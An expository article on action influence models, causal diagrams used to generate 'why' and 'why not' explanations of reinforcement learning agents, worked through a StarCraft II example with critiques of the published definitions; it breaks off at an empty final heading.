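# Action influence models and distal explanations of reinforcement learning agents

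## Reinforcement learning agents, causal models and what counts as an explanation

An action influence model is a causal diagram of an artificial agent's environment. The nodes are variables, and the arrows run from causes to effects. Each arrow is labelled with the action that brings about the effect. Researchers use these diagrams to explain the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error.

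The standard example comes from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies to destroy each other. An agent with twelve workers, one supply depot, two barracks and twenty-two fighting units builds another supply depot. Barracks train units, and supply depots raise the number of units a player may have. A viewer who expected more barracks asks why the agent did not build them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) works through this case, and most of the definitions below serve to answer the viewer's question.

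### What the agent learns

The counts of workers, depots, barracks and units are part of a state, a description of the situation at one moment. Madumal and colleagues reduced the game to nine state variables and four actions, which *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Madumal, 2020) lists. The other variables are the enemy's location, the health and location of the agent's units, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train an offensive unit or attack. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number the designer uses to mark how well things are going. The agent picks an action in each state using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network.

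A Markov decision process gathers these parts into a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T gives, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state, and R gives the reward. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The value of a policy π from a starting state s₀ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it follows π throughout:

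V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, π(s₀)) + γ R(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ² R(s₂, π(s₂)) + … ]

An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, offer a second interpretation of γ, in which the process ends with probability 1 − γ at each step.

Given T and R, a computer can calculate an optimal policy without any trials. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent neither knows T and R nor learns them explicitly. It acts, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher rewards. After training, the StarCraft agent tends to build a depot in the state above, and some algorithms also give it an estimate of each action's long-run reward. These estimates might rank the depot above the barracks, but they don't show how many more units another barracks would have led to, how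 soon, or with what effect on the enemy. Madumal and colleagues go beyond the policy for this reason, since a "why not" question is about events that never happened.

### Structural causal models and the coffee robot

A structural causal model represents how some variables fix the values of others, and so it can give the effects of changes that nobody made. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, set out the version on which the work on agents builds. They divide the variables into two groups. Exogenous variables get their values from factors outside the model. Endogenous variables get theirs from other variables, and each of them has a structural equation, a function that computes its value from its direct causes. Every variable also has a range, the set of values it can take. In symbols, a signature (U, V, R) lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables and the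 ranges, and a model adds a set F with one function for each member of V. (The R for ranges is unrelated to the R for rewards.)

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up to the StarCraft paper, illustrates the definition with a robot that fetches coffee. Six variables describe the state, each either 0 or 1: whether the robot is in the right place (L), whether it is wet (W), whether it has an umbrella (Umb), whether it is raining (Rn), whether the robot has coffee (C) and whether the user has coffee (Usr). Rain is exogenous, because nothing the robot does affects the weather. The other five are endogenous. The user has coffee only if the robot has coffee and is in the right place, so the equation is a product:

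Usr = C × L

The paper prints C + L, which would equal 1 for a robot that has coffee but is still in the shop. This contradicts the paper's remark that both conditions must hold. The example also swaps the letters for the two groups of variables. In Halpern and Pearl's notation, U is the set of exogenous variables and V the set of endogenous ones.

The example gives only one equation, but a full model needs one for each endogenous variable. For instance, if the robot gets wet whenever it goes out in the rain without an umbrella, then on any trip W = Rn × (1 − Umb), where Rn is exogenous. The equations for C, L and Umb are harder to write because those variables change when the robot buys coffee, moves or picks up an umbrella, and an ordinary structural causal model has no special place for an agent's actions. Action influence models extend structural causal models to include these actions.

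An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside the model and discards that variable's own equation, leaving the other equations unchanged. Taking the coffee away from a robot beside the user gives Usr = 0 × 1 = 0. Pouring the user a cup from another pot sets Usr to 1 but doesn't change C, because no equation computes C from Usr. Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign in a structural equation to an assignment in a programming language, which works in only one direction.

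A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. To evaluate one, Halpern and Pearl keep the exogenous variables at their actual values, intervene on the variable in question and solve the equations again. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes counterfactuals from simpler predictions of an action's effect, which are the usual concern of reinforcement learning. "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" calls for such a prediction. Whether braking hard prevented the accident is a counterfactual question because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, and knowing the effects of actions is not generally enough to answer it. The viewer's question about the barracks is also counterfactual.

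An actual cause is what brought about one specific event, rather than what tends to bring about events of that kind. Halpern and Pearl set three conditions. The candidate cause and the event must both have happened. The event must depend on the candidate, so that it would not have occurred if the candidate had been different, perhaps with certain other variables held at chosen values. And the candidate must include nothing unnecessary. Holding other variables fixed handles cases where a backup cause would have been enough. If two arsonists each drop a match and either match would have burned the forest, removing the first match alone changes nothing, but the fire depends on the first match when the second is held as not dropped. A further restriction rules out values that would interfere with the process that actually produced the event.

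Applied to the robot, the definition gives two causes. With L at 1, changing C to 0 leaves the user without coffee, so C = 1 is an actual cause by itself, and so is L = 1. *Distal Explanations* instead names the pair (C = 1, L = 1) as the actual cause, which breaks the third condition. In the parallel case of a forest that burns only if both matches fall, Halpern and Pearl count each match as a separate cause. The result does not depend on which version of their definition is used, because a cause without which the event would not have happened still qualifies under the stricter one proposed in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The error is small, but without the third condition, "the robot had coffee, was in the right place and carried an umbrella" would also count as the cause of the delivery.

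Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that all such judgments are relative to a model. Whoever builds the model chooses its variables, and a factor left out, such as the oxygen in the forest, cannot be identified as a cause. They see this as a virtue because it shifts the debate to which model better represents the situation. For an agent in a game, that means asking who drew the causal diagram and whether it is correct.

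### Why "why" usually means "why this and not that"

An explanation consists of the event to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum, and the causes offered for it, the explanans. In the viewer's question, the explanandum is an action of the agent. That action could have very many causes, and a definition of cause does not determine which of them to mention. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, narrow the list by what the listener knows. They define an explanation as a fact that the listener is not certain of and that would be an actual cause if true. Someone who can see the robot at the user's desk needs to hear only that it has the coffee. This approach is easier for a person talking to a friend than for a program talking to strangers, and Madumal and colleagues assume no knowledge of what the listener already believes.

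The question can also narrow the list. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and finds that explanations are contrastive. People usually ask why P happened rather than Q, where P is the fact and Q, often left unspoken, is the foil or contrast case. When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly said it was because that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed banks instead of earning an honest living.

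Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, gives two reasons why the foil matters. People tend to ask for an explanation when something surprises them, so the foil shows what they expected and what they may not understand. A contrastive answer is also shorter. Suppose a program labels a picture "crow" and a user asks why it did not choose "magpie". The beak, feathers, wings and feet are all reasons to say "crow", but a magpie has them too. Only differences, such as the magpie's white colouring, help answer the question. Miller takes this rule from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose Difference Condition says that an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must name something that helped to cause P and that had no counterpart among the events leading up to Q's failure to happen. In StarCraft, "to build up the army and destroy the enemy" is a true reason to build a depot, but it is equally a reason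 to build barracks, so it cannot be the whole answer to why an agent built a depot rather than barracks.

Not every philosopher accepts that contrastive questions are a separate kind. Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary question about a compound fact, "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that the compound question requires a full account of why P occurred and another of why Q did not, when the person asking wanted only the difference. For explaining agents, Lipton's view seems more useful. An agent that takes one action at a time leaves every other action untaken at every step, and a complete account of why it didn't take each one would overwhelm the user. Some questions have no particular foil, and Miller notes that a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber includes them as plain-fact questions, so the evidence supports only the claim that why-questions are usually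 contrastive.

Studies of software users also support this. Madumal and colleagues cite 2009 work by Lim, Dey and Avrahami that found users most demanded "why" and "why not" explanations, and they restrict their own method to those two forms. Miller adds that Haynes and colleagues found users of a virtual aviation pilot especially keen on information about contrast cases. Much earlier, users of MYCIN, a medical expert system, could already ask why it had not done a particular thing.

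### From relevant variables to causal graphs

Earlier researchers explained choices in Markov decision processes by pointing to variables that mattered. In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) designed their explanations for power-plant operators, who must absorb a lot of information in an emergency before they can correct the fault. Khan and colleagues credit Elizalde's group with an approach in which the program looks at the variables that determine a state's value, finds the one that the recommended action affects most, and inserts it in a ready-made sentence. The operator learns which reading to watch but not what later follows from it.

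Khan and colleagues extended the idea beyond a single variable and a single step. They calculate how often a policy is expected to bring the process to each kind of situation, and multiply each frequency by the reward found there. The value of the policy is the sum of these products, so each product can serve as a reason. Their program keeps the smallest set of reasons that still proves the action optimal, meaning that the total would exceed the value of any other action even if every omitted situation brought the lowest possible reward. A template turns each reason into a sentence, for instance that this action is likely to lead to a certain situation about so many times, more often than any other action. In a system that advised university students on courses, one or two of four possible reasons were enough in all 182 cases. In a system that guided people with dementia through washing their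 hands, the explanations needed between two and six of nineteen possible reasons.

This method is more careful than the label "relevant variable explanation" suggests, and it is partly contrastive because it compares an action with the alternatives. Madumal and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that previous models lack contrastive explanations, though *Distal Explanations* credits Khan and colleagues with attempting them. The method is still limited because its frequencies depend on the transition probabilities T, which a model-free agent does not have. Its explanations also link an action to an eventual situation without giving the steps between them, so a student learns that a pair of courses leads to a completed requirement but not how. The version later used as a baseline for action influence models explains even less, since it uses only one of the three templates,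 in the form "Action A is likely to increase relevant variable P".

Prashan Madumal, Tim Miller, Liz Sonenberg and Frank Vetere, all of the University of Melbourne, proposed action influence models in a 2019 paper, published at the AAAI conference in 2020. They argue, as Madumal does again in his doctoral summary, that people understand events through causal models and will find explanations with the same structure natural. Their explanations give the causal path from an action to its effects as well as the relevant variables. In their StarCraft graph, an arrow labelled with the action of building a depot leads to the number of depots, and further arrows lead from there to the size of the army and then to the enemy units and buildings destroyed. The answer to a "why" question can use that path, and the answer to a "why not" question can compare it with the path that starts from the barracks.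 Equations fitted to the agent's training record supply the quantities along each path. A person has to specify the arrows, which Madumal and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness of the approach.

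## Action influence models

An action influence model is a structural causal model with the agent's actions added. Madumal and colleagues define it as a signature (U, V, R, A) and a set F of structural equations. A is the set of actions, and U, V and R are the same as in Halpern and Pearl's signature.

An ordinary model has one equation for each endogenous variable, while an action influence model has one for each "unique action set" that influences the variable. The equation F_X.A gives the value of a variable X when the agent takes action A, and its inputs are the direct causes of X under that action. The term "action set" suggests that several actions could share an equation, such as two styles of attack with the same effect. In the StarCraft II example, every set contains a single action, so a variable has as many equations as there are actions that change it.

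The definition also represents goals as reward variables, which are the variables with an out-degree of 0, meaning no arrow leaves them. The action influence graph, a drawing of the model, omits the exogenous variables.

### The StarCraft II graph

The graph for the StarCraft II agent has nine nodes and twelve arrows. W, S and B stand for the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks. An, Ah and Al stand for the number, health and location of the agent's own units, and El for the enemy's location. Du and Db stand for the enemy units and buildings destroyed. The action labels are As (build a supply depot), Ab (build barracks), Am (train a unit) and Aa (attack).

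Workers put up the buildings, so an arrow labelled As runs from W to S and another, labelled Ab, from W to B. Two arrows labelled Am lead to An, one from S and one from B. The other eight carry the label Aa. Their number fits a simple pattern, in which An, Ah, Al and El each have one arrow to Du and one to Db: the damage an attack does depends on how many units take part, how healthy they are, and where they and the enemy stand. On this reading the model has five equations:

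S = F_S.As(W)

B = F_B.Ab(W)

An = F_An.Am(S, B)

Du = F_Du.Aa(An, Ah, Al, El)

Db = F_Db.Aa(An, Ah, Al, El)

The arrows need labels because an influence can depend on the action, as the equation for An shows. Barracks produce the units and depots cap their number, so the result of training depends on both. Building a depot raises the cap, but the army stays the same size until the agent trains more units. The arrow from S to An therefore holds for only one of the four actions, training. Du and Db are the reward variables because no arrow leaves them.

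The arrows along a path through the graph can have different labels. The path from a new depot to the enemy's losses has arrows labelled As, Am and Aa, so the depot contributes to those losses only if the agent later trains units and attacks with them.

The graph simplifies even this reduced game. It omits the rules that barracks require at least one existing depot and that everything costs money, both of which Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) list for a smaller StarCraft II task in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*. No arrow leads to W, Ah, Al or El, so these variables have no equations, and Halpern and Pearl would class them as exogenous. As a result, an attack in the model changes the enemy's losses but never the size, health or position of the agent's own army.

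### The action as a node and the action as a label

An ordinary causal model has no labels on its arrows, so the action becomes another node. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, treats states, actions and rewards as endogenous variables and represents the environment's randomness with exogenous ones. A StarCraft II graph of this kind would have arrows to An from S, B and the action. As Bareinboim and colleagues explain, an arrow means only that a function may use a certain input, and the function may in fact ignore it. The graph would not show that depots and barracks matter only when the agent trains a unit, because that fact would be inside the equation for An.

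Yu and colleagues compare the two kinds of graph in a vacuum world with two squares. The state has three variables: the vacuum cleaner's position, whether square 1 is clean and whether square 2 is clean. The cleaner can move left, move right or suck up dirt. A fourth variable, failure, records whether it tried to move past the edge. These rules settle which arrows each graph needs:

| Variable after the action | Direct causes in the ordinary graph | Under Left | Under Right | Under Suck |
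|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | position, action | none (always square 1) | none (always square 2) | position |
| Square 1 clean | square 1 clean, position, action | square 1 clean | square 1 clean | square 1 clean, position |
| Square 2 clean | square 2 clean, position, action | square 2 clean | square 2 clean | square 2 clean, position |
| Failure | position, action | position | position | none (never fails) |

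The ordinary graph has ten arrows, which apply whatever the cleaner does, while the action influence graph has eleven, each belonging to one action. Suppose square 1 is clean, square 2 is dirty, and the cleaner moves right from square 1. In the ordinary graph, an arrow connects position to the cleanliness of square 2. In the action influence graph, that arrow exists only under Suck, which shows that moving right does not clean anything and helps only if the cleaner sucks next.

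Yu and colleagues describe an action influence model as a collection of ordinary causal models, one for each action. Each of the last three columns of the table is one of these models. Their description requires an equation for every pair of action and variable, which makes twelve in the vacuum world and would make thirty-six in StarCraft II. Madumal and colleagues need only five because they write no equation for a variable that an action does not change, whereas a complete model for each action must include equations such as "square 1 stays as it was".

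An ordinary model with known equations already contains everything in the labelled graph. Fixing the action node at Left and deleting the inputs that no longer matter gives the Left column. The labelled graph lets a person see which dependencies hold for the action in question, but it has disadvantages when a program must learn it from data. Yu and colleagues point out that each recorded step then helps train only one action's model, that the separate models duplicate each other (Left and Right must both learn that moving doesn't affect the dirt), and that an infinite set of actions would need infinitely many models. They therefore learn an ordinary model first and convert it.

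An action can also enter a causal model as an intervention. In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), an action sets certain variables to given values, and the program skips their equations for that step. The action affects other variables only through the graph, from the next step on. Building a depot would then set the new number of depots directly, whereas an action influence model has to compute that number from the number of workers, using F_S.As.

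### Fitting the equations

Madumal and colleagues assume that someone has supplied the graph, and the program learns the functions while the agent learns its policy. After each step, the program saves the state, action, reward and next state as a transition. From time to time it draws a mini-batch, a small random group of saved transitions. For each transition it updates only the functions that belong to the action taken, so a step on which the agent built a depot changes only F_S.As. The inputs come from the state before the action, and the target comes from the state after it. The update doesn't use the stored reward, because none of the functions has it as an output.

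Madumal and colleagues tried three kinds of function. Linear regression multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results. A decision tree groups the transitions by yes-or-no questions about the inputs and predicts each group's average. A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, can fit curved relationships. On the StarCraft II data, fitting took 0.144 seconds with linear regression, 0.025 seconds with a decision tree and 3.33 seconds with the neural network. Madumal and colleagues judged that the neural network added little and that linear regression was adequate in most cases.

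The following transitions, with invented numbers, show how a program would fit the equation for An:

| Action taken | Depots | Barracks | Own units before | Own units after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a unit | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Train a unit | 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Train a unit | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Train a unit | 3 | 2 | 15 | 16 |
| Build a depot | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The program ignores the last row here and uses it for F_S.As. For the other four it looks for coefficients in An = b₀ + b₁S + b₂B. Suppose all three coefficients start at 0 and the program draws the top row. It predicts 0 units where there were 6. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes each coefficient by 0.1 times the error times the input, which adds 0.6 to each, and the prediction for that row rises to 1.8. With many such updates and a shrinking learning rate, the coefficients approach the least-squares solution:

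An = −2 + 3S + 4B

This equation predicts 5, 11, 9 and 15 units for the four rows, so each prediction is off by one.

The coefficient of 4 for barracks averages two different effects. Having a second barracks goes with 2 more units when there is one depot (8 against 6) and 6 more when there are three (16 against 10). The game's rules would produce such a pattern, since extra barracks are of little use to an army near its cap. A linear equation can't represent this difference because it adds the contributions of depots and barracks separately. Yet the difference may be the whole answer for a viewer who asks why the agent built a depot and not barracks. Madumal and colleagues list their strong assumption of linearity among the limitations of the StarCraft II study. A decision tree could keep the cases apart by splitting first on depots and then on barracks.

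Choosing another kind of function would not fix a further problem, which is that a structural equation computes a variable from the other variables and never from its own earlier value. Each training action in the table added exactly one unit, so "the number before, plus one" would fit all four rows perfectly, but the definition does not allow it. The program instead fits a relationship between the size of the base and the size of the army over the agent's whole history. Agents tend to have more depots late in a game, when they also have more units, so the coefficient of 3 may not be the number of units one more depot would add. The equation also returns the same number for an army of 9 and an army of 22 if the depots and barracks are the same.

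An action influence model need not predict the whole next state, which is its main difference from the models used in model-based reinforcement learning. A model-based agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose or practise actions, so it needs the whole next state, whatever the action. The five StarCraft II equations never give the next value of W, Ah, Al or El, so they can't be used to simulate a game. Madumal and colleagues recognise the resemblance to model-based methods but say that they want only an approximation good enough to explain particular decisions. Yu and colleagues' model does predict every variable of the next state, and they train agents on its predictions.

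### Hidden causes, time and goals

Madumal and colleagues describe the agent's present situation by setting every state variable to its observed value, which they call the actual instantiation. They note that this effectively makes the exogenous variables irrelevant. Because every variable already has a value, the equations are needed only to answer questions about actions the agent did not take.

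The standard procedure for such questions, which Halpern and Pearl follow, holds the exogenous variables at their actual values, which must first be inferred. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) calls this step abduction, which uses what happened to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables. *Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) gives a worked example that infers the hidden values behind three observed values, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, before changing the second variable to 2.

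The invented equation shows what abduction adds. It predicts 5 units for the top row of the table, but there were 6. If the equation is right, some hidden factor accounts for the extra unit. To find how many units there would have been with two barracks, the standard procedure keeps that factor and gets 9 + 1 = 10. An action influence model omits abduction and gets 9. Under the classification in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, a calculation that intervenes without abduction answers an interventional question (what effect an action will have), not a counterfactual one.

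How much this matters depends on when the viewer asks. When the agent chooses to build barracks, nobody has evidence yet about the luck that will affect the results, so an interventional answer is reasonable. But some hidden facts already exist at that moment. The agent sees only part of the map, and the enemy may have a large army out of sight. Earlier battles give some indication of this. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites methods that infer such hidden factors from recorded sequences of events, so using this evidence is possible in principle. An action influence model, however, gives the same answer in any two situations with the same nine values, whatever happened before.

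A second difficulty is that the fitted equations run from one step to the next, but the graph has only one node for each variable, which represents it at every step. The path from a new depot to the enemy's losses takes at least three steps, since it needs three different actions, but the graph doesn't show how long it will take. Because the graph must be acyclic, it also can't represent feedback. Destroying enemy units helps the agent's own units survive, and the survivors destroy more of the enemy, but the graph includes only the arrow from An to Du and has to omit the return arrow. The same restriction keeps a variable's own past out of its equation.

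Models that give each variable a separate node for each time step avoid cycles. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, every arrow runs from one step to the next, so the graph is always acyclic. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) also rules out arrows within a step or backwards in time, and assumes that every variable has an arrow to its own next value. Yu and colleagues apply the idea to explanations by copying the variables once for each future step and, at each step, drawing the arrows that hold under the action chosen there. In one of their examples, an agent builds supply depots, and the explanation lists the results in order. The number of depots rises immediately from 7 to 11, the barracks go from 1 to 3 after two steps and to 6 after three, and the marines, the basic infantry units, go from 0 to 6 after four. This approach makes the graph several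 times larger and requires predicting the agent's later actions.

The definition of a reward variable depends only on the shape of the graph, not on the agent's reward function. *Distal Explanations* reports that the StarCraft II agent earns its reward for destroying enemy units and buildings, which are the two nodes without outgoing arrows, so the definition gives the right result there. This match depends on the person who drew the graph. If that person added a variable for the agent's own losses and drew no arrow from it, the losses would become a goal. The definition can also miss a real goal. In the task that Yu and colleagues use, the agent earns 1 point for each new marine. If a designer gave the same reward to an agent in the larger game and kept the same graph, An would still have outgoing arrows and could not be a reward variable. Explanations would then present destroying the enemy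 as the agent's goal, even though the agent earned nothing for it.

Every finite acyclic graph has at least one node with no outgoing arrows, so under the definition every agent has a goal, even one that acts at random. A builder can reduce the risk by adding an explicit node for each source of reward, with arrows from the variables that determine it. Similarly, Yu and colleagues write the total reward as a sum of reward variables, each calculated from the recorded step by a rule that the user supplies, and search the graph for paths that end at those variables.

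## Answering "why" and "why not" from the graph

Madumal and colleagues generate answers to the questions "Why A?" and "Why not A?", where A is one of the agent's actions. Answering "why" requires only the graph and the agent's current state. Answering "why not" also requires the fitted equations, because the agent didn't take the action in question.

### "Why": following the arrows to the goal

A complete explanation of an action consists of three groups of variables with their current values:

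(X_r = x_r, X_h = x_h, X_i = x_i)

X_h is the head node, the variable that the action changes directly. X_r contains the reward nodes reached by following the arrows from X_h, and X_i contains every node in between. Together they make up the action's causal chain.

A depth-first search finds the chain by following one path to its end before going back to try the next. The arrow for building a supply depot points to S, so the search starts there. The only arrow out of S leads to An, the number of the agent's units. From An the search reaches Du, the enemy units destroyed, which no arrow leaves. It then returns to An and reaches Db, the enemy buildings destroyed, and no paths remain:

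S → An → [Du, Db]

In the state that prompted the viewer's question, the complete explanation is S = 1, An = 22, Du = 10 and Db = 7. These values describe the moment of the choice. The army had already destroyed those ten units before the new depot existed, and nothing in a "why" answer estimates how many more the depot will help to destroy. The search also ignores the labels on the arrows, so it crosses arrows for training and attacking to explain an act of building. (A later extension of the model names a future action as part of the explanation.)

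In a large graph the complete chain could overwhelm the user. Madumal and colleagues therefore define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps the head node and the reward nodes but only some of the nodes between them:

(X_r = x_r, X_h = x_h, X_p = x_p)

X_p contains the nodes in the chain with an arrow straight into a reward node. This shortening removes nothing for any of the four StarCraft II actions. The chains for supply depots and barracks have only one middle node, An, which leads straight to the rewards. The chain for training a unit starts at An. An attack changes Du and Db directly, so its chain starts and ends at the same nodes, and the explanation gives destroying enemy units as the reason for destroying enemy units.

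The definition leaves out the middle nodes of a longer chain. Suppose the agent could also train workers, and the graph had an arrow for this action pointing to W, the number of workers. The complete chain would be W → [S, B] → An → [Du, Db], and the minimally complete explanation would keep only W, An, Du and Db. A user would learn that more workers lead to a larger army, but not that they do so by building depots and barracks. Madumal and colleagues also describe the shortened chain informally, as the first and last arrows of the complete chain with the nodes at both ends of each. Here, that description would keep S and B, since the first arrows point to them, so the chain would not be shortened at all.

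Madumal and colleagues keep the two ends for psychological reasons. They cite a 1997 paper by McClure and Hilton as showing that the goal is the most important thing to mention when explaining an action. Since the goal alone gives only a long-term motive, they add the head node as the immediate reason. They consider a reward to be a mere number, so they take the variables just before it as the goal that a person can understand. The StarCraft II graph doesn't fit this description, because its reward nodes are already understandable counts of destroyed units and buildings, and the explanations use those counts as the goal.

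McClure and Hilton's evidence is more mixed than this use of it suggests. Their subtitle is "When preconditions are better explanations than goals". *Constraints on equifinality*, a follow-up by McClure and colleagues (2001), reports that people prefer goals as explanations of common actions but prefer preconditions for actions that need substantial resources, especially when something obstructs the action. In two further studies, participants rated preconditions as equal to or better than goals for extreme events, which they saw as less controllable. These judgments were about people, not game agents, but they suggest a gap in the definition. An army large enough to win takes many resources to build, and a viewer who sees an attack may want to know what made it possible. The search runs only forwards from the head node, so it never reaches W, S or B when the question is about an attack.

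### "Why not": simulating the rejected action

A "why not" answer compares the causal chain of the action the agent took with that of the action it rejected. The variables in the chosen action's chain have their current values. For the rejected action, Madumal and colleagues define a counterfactual instantiation, a set of values for the case where the agent takes that action. The variables that feed into the rejected action keep their current values. The program then computes the action's head node from its structural equation, puts the result into the next equation along the chain, and continues to the reward nodes.

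A minimally complete contrastive explanation has the form (X′ = x′, Y′ = y′, X_r = x_r). X′ comes from the minimally complete explanation of the chosen action, and Y′ comes from that of the rejected action. According to the accompanying text, X′ and Y′ should contain only what differs between the two. X_r contains the reward nodes of the chosen action.

In the published example, a viewer asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The counterfactual instantiation changes one value, the number of supply depots (S), from 1 to 3. The explanation is ([S = 1], [S = 3], [Du = 10, Db = 7]), which a template turns into a sentence saying that building a supply depot is "more desirable" because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings.

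These published values don't follow from the definition. The next table compares them with the values the definition would give for the rejected action, building barracks.

| Variable | Current state | Published counterfactual | Counterfactual under the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers (W) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots (S) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Barracks (B) | 2 | 2 | F_B.Ab(12) |
| Own units (An) | 22 | 22 | F_An.Am(1, new B) |
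| Enemy units destroyed (Du) | 10 | 10 | F_Du.Aa(new An, Ah, Al, El) |
| Enemy buildings destroyed (Db) | 7 | 7 | F_Db.Aa(new An, Ah, Al, El) |

Simulating the choice to build barracks should change the number of barracks, and through it the army and the enemy's losses. It should not change the number of depots (S), which is the head node of the action the agent actually took. In the published example, however, S changes and everything else stays the same. Even if the change to S were correct, the number of army units (An) should have changed too, because its equation has S as an input.

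The example better fits the informal description of a counterfactual instantiation, which Madumal and colleagues say gives the "optimal" conditions under which the agent would select the rejected action. On this reading, the agent would have built barracks if it had already had three depots, which is a sensible explanation to give the viewer. They add that the explanation needs "the optimal/maximum value" of S at that moment. They don't say how they obtained the 3, but it likely came from the equation for depots, F_S.As(12). If so, "optimal" is too strong. That equation learned how many depots the agent tended to have after building one with a given number of workers, so 3 would be a typical number for twelve workers and not necessarily the best one.

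The notation for selecting differences also has a problem. The definition chooses the largest X′ whose overlap with Y′ is not empty, but it should presumably require an empty overlap, since an overlap contains what two sets share. Even with this correction, the definition doesn't produce the published result. The depot's chain contains S, An, Du and Db, and the barracks chain contains B, An, Du and Db. Removing the values they share in the published example leaves S = 1 for the depot and B = 2 for the barracks. The example instead contrasts S = 1 with S = 3, although S is not on the barracks chain.

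Following the definition exactly would cause a different difficulty, because it compares observed values with predicted ones. Take the invented equation from the previous section, An = −2 + 3S + 4B, and suppose that F_B.Ab(12) is 3. With one depot and three barracks, the equation predicts 13 units, while the current army has 22. Comparing these numbers would suggest that building barracks shrinks the army by nine units. This apparent loss arises because the equation underestimates the current army, predicting only 9 units for the base that the agent has now.

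Simulating both actions would remove this distortion. If F_S.As(12) is 3, the predicted army is −2 + 9 + 8 = 15 with the depot and 13 with the barracks. The two extra units would be a reason to prefer the depot that a viewer could understand. With other numbers, the barracks might lead to the larger army, and the designer would see that the equations disagree with the agent's choice. The published procedure can't reveal this disagreement, because its template describes the chosen action as "more desirable" whatever the numbers are.

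### What the answer tells the viewer

The definition includes the reward nodes in every contrastive answer. All four actions in the StarCraft II graph lead to both reward nodes, so the answers to all twelve possible questions of the form "why A rather than B?" end with the same goal. The goal in the template sentence is therefore as much a reason to build barracks as to build a depot.

That leaves "to have more supply depots", which is true by definition of building a supply depot. The informative part of the example is the contrast between one depot and three, but the sentence omits both numbers. "The agent has one supply depot and would have built barracks if it had three" would answer the question using the same data and make a claim that a viewer could check.

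Madumal and colleagues say their comparison of chains is an instance of Lipton's Difference Condition. Miller compares this condition with an earlier account of "why P rather than Q?" by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis required an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q, had Q happened. For example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because a university in Melbourne had invited him, and that invitation presumably would not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. Simulating the rejected action gives a hypothetical course of events, so the method is closer to Lewis's version than to Lipton's, which concerns only what actually happened.

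Both philosophers also look at what came before the event, whereas a causal chain in an action influence graph lists what comes after the action. The invitation came before the visit and helped bring it about, but the larger army comes after the depot, if it comes at all. Miller's model of contrastive explanation includes a planning example in which the graph represents what causes an agent to select an action. Miller notes that this graph looks somewhat inverted compared with one that shows how actions achieve goals. The StarCraft II graph shows how actions achieve goals, although the viewer is asking why the agent selected an action.

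Miller also distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q did not happen, from "Why P but Q?", where both events happened in different situations. For example, a viewer might ask why the agent built a depot now but barracks in a similar position two minutes earlier. A program could compare the two recorded states without simulating anything, but Madumal and colleagues' definitions don't cover this second type of question because they deal with only one state at a time.

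### Whether a causal chain is a cause

An answer of the form "the agent built a depot because of S, An, Du and Db" can be wrong because the depot might have no effect on the army, for instance when the army is far below its cap and the barracks are the bottleneck. The graph would still contain the path, since an arrow means only that an equation may use a variable. A program could detect this error by changing S in the equations and checking whether Du changes.

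The second possible error concerns the agent's choice. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, S = 1 is an actual cause of the choice only if the agent would have chosen differently with another value of S, perhaps with some other variables held at particular values. The procedure for answering "why" and "why not" questions doesn't test this, because it searches the graph without using the policy. Two agents that build a depot in the same state therefore get the same explanation, even if one of them builds a depot in every state.

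In the published example, one could run this test by setting S to 3, leaving the other variables alone, and running the policy to see whether the agent now builds barracks. If it does, the number of depots made the difference. If it still builds a depot, then either S was irrelevant or another condition would have been enough without it. Madumal and colleagues don't include this step, although their sequel comes closer by taking counterfactuals from a small decision tree that imitates the agent.

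They could reply that they never set out to find such causes, since their stated aim is to explain behaviour using knowledge of how actions influence the environment. People often explain an action by its purpose, which lies in the future, as when someone boils water to make tea. But a purpose explains an action only if the action somehow depended on it. If someone boils water to steam open an envelope and also ends up with tea, "to make tea" names a real effect but is a false explanation. A search through a graph of effects can't distinguish these two cases.

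### Computing the causes of a choice

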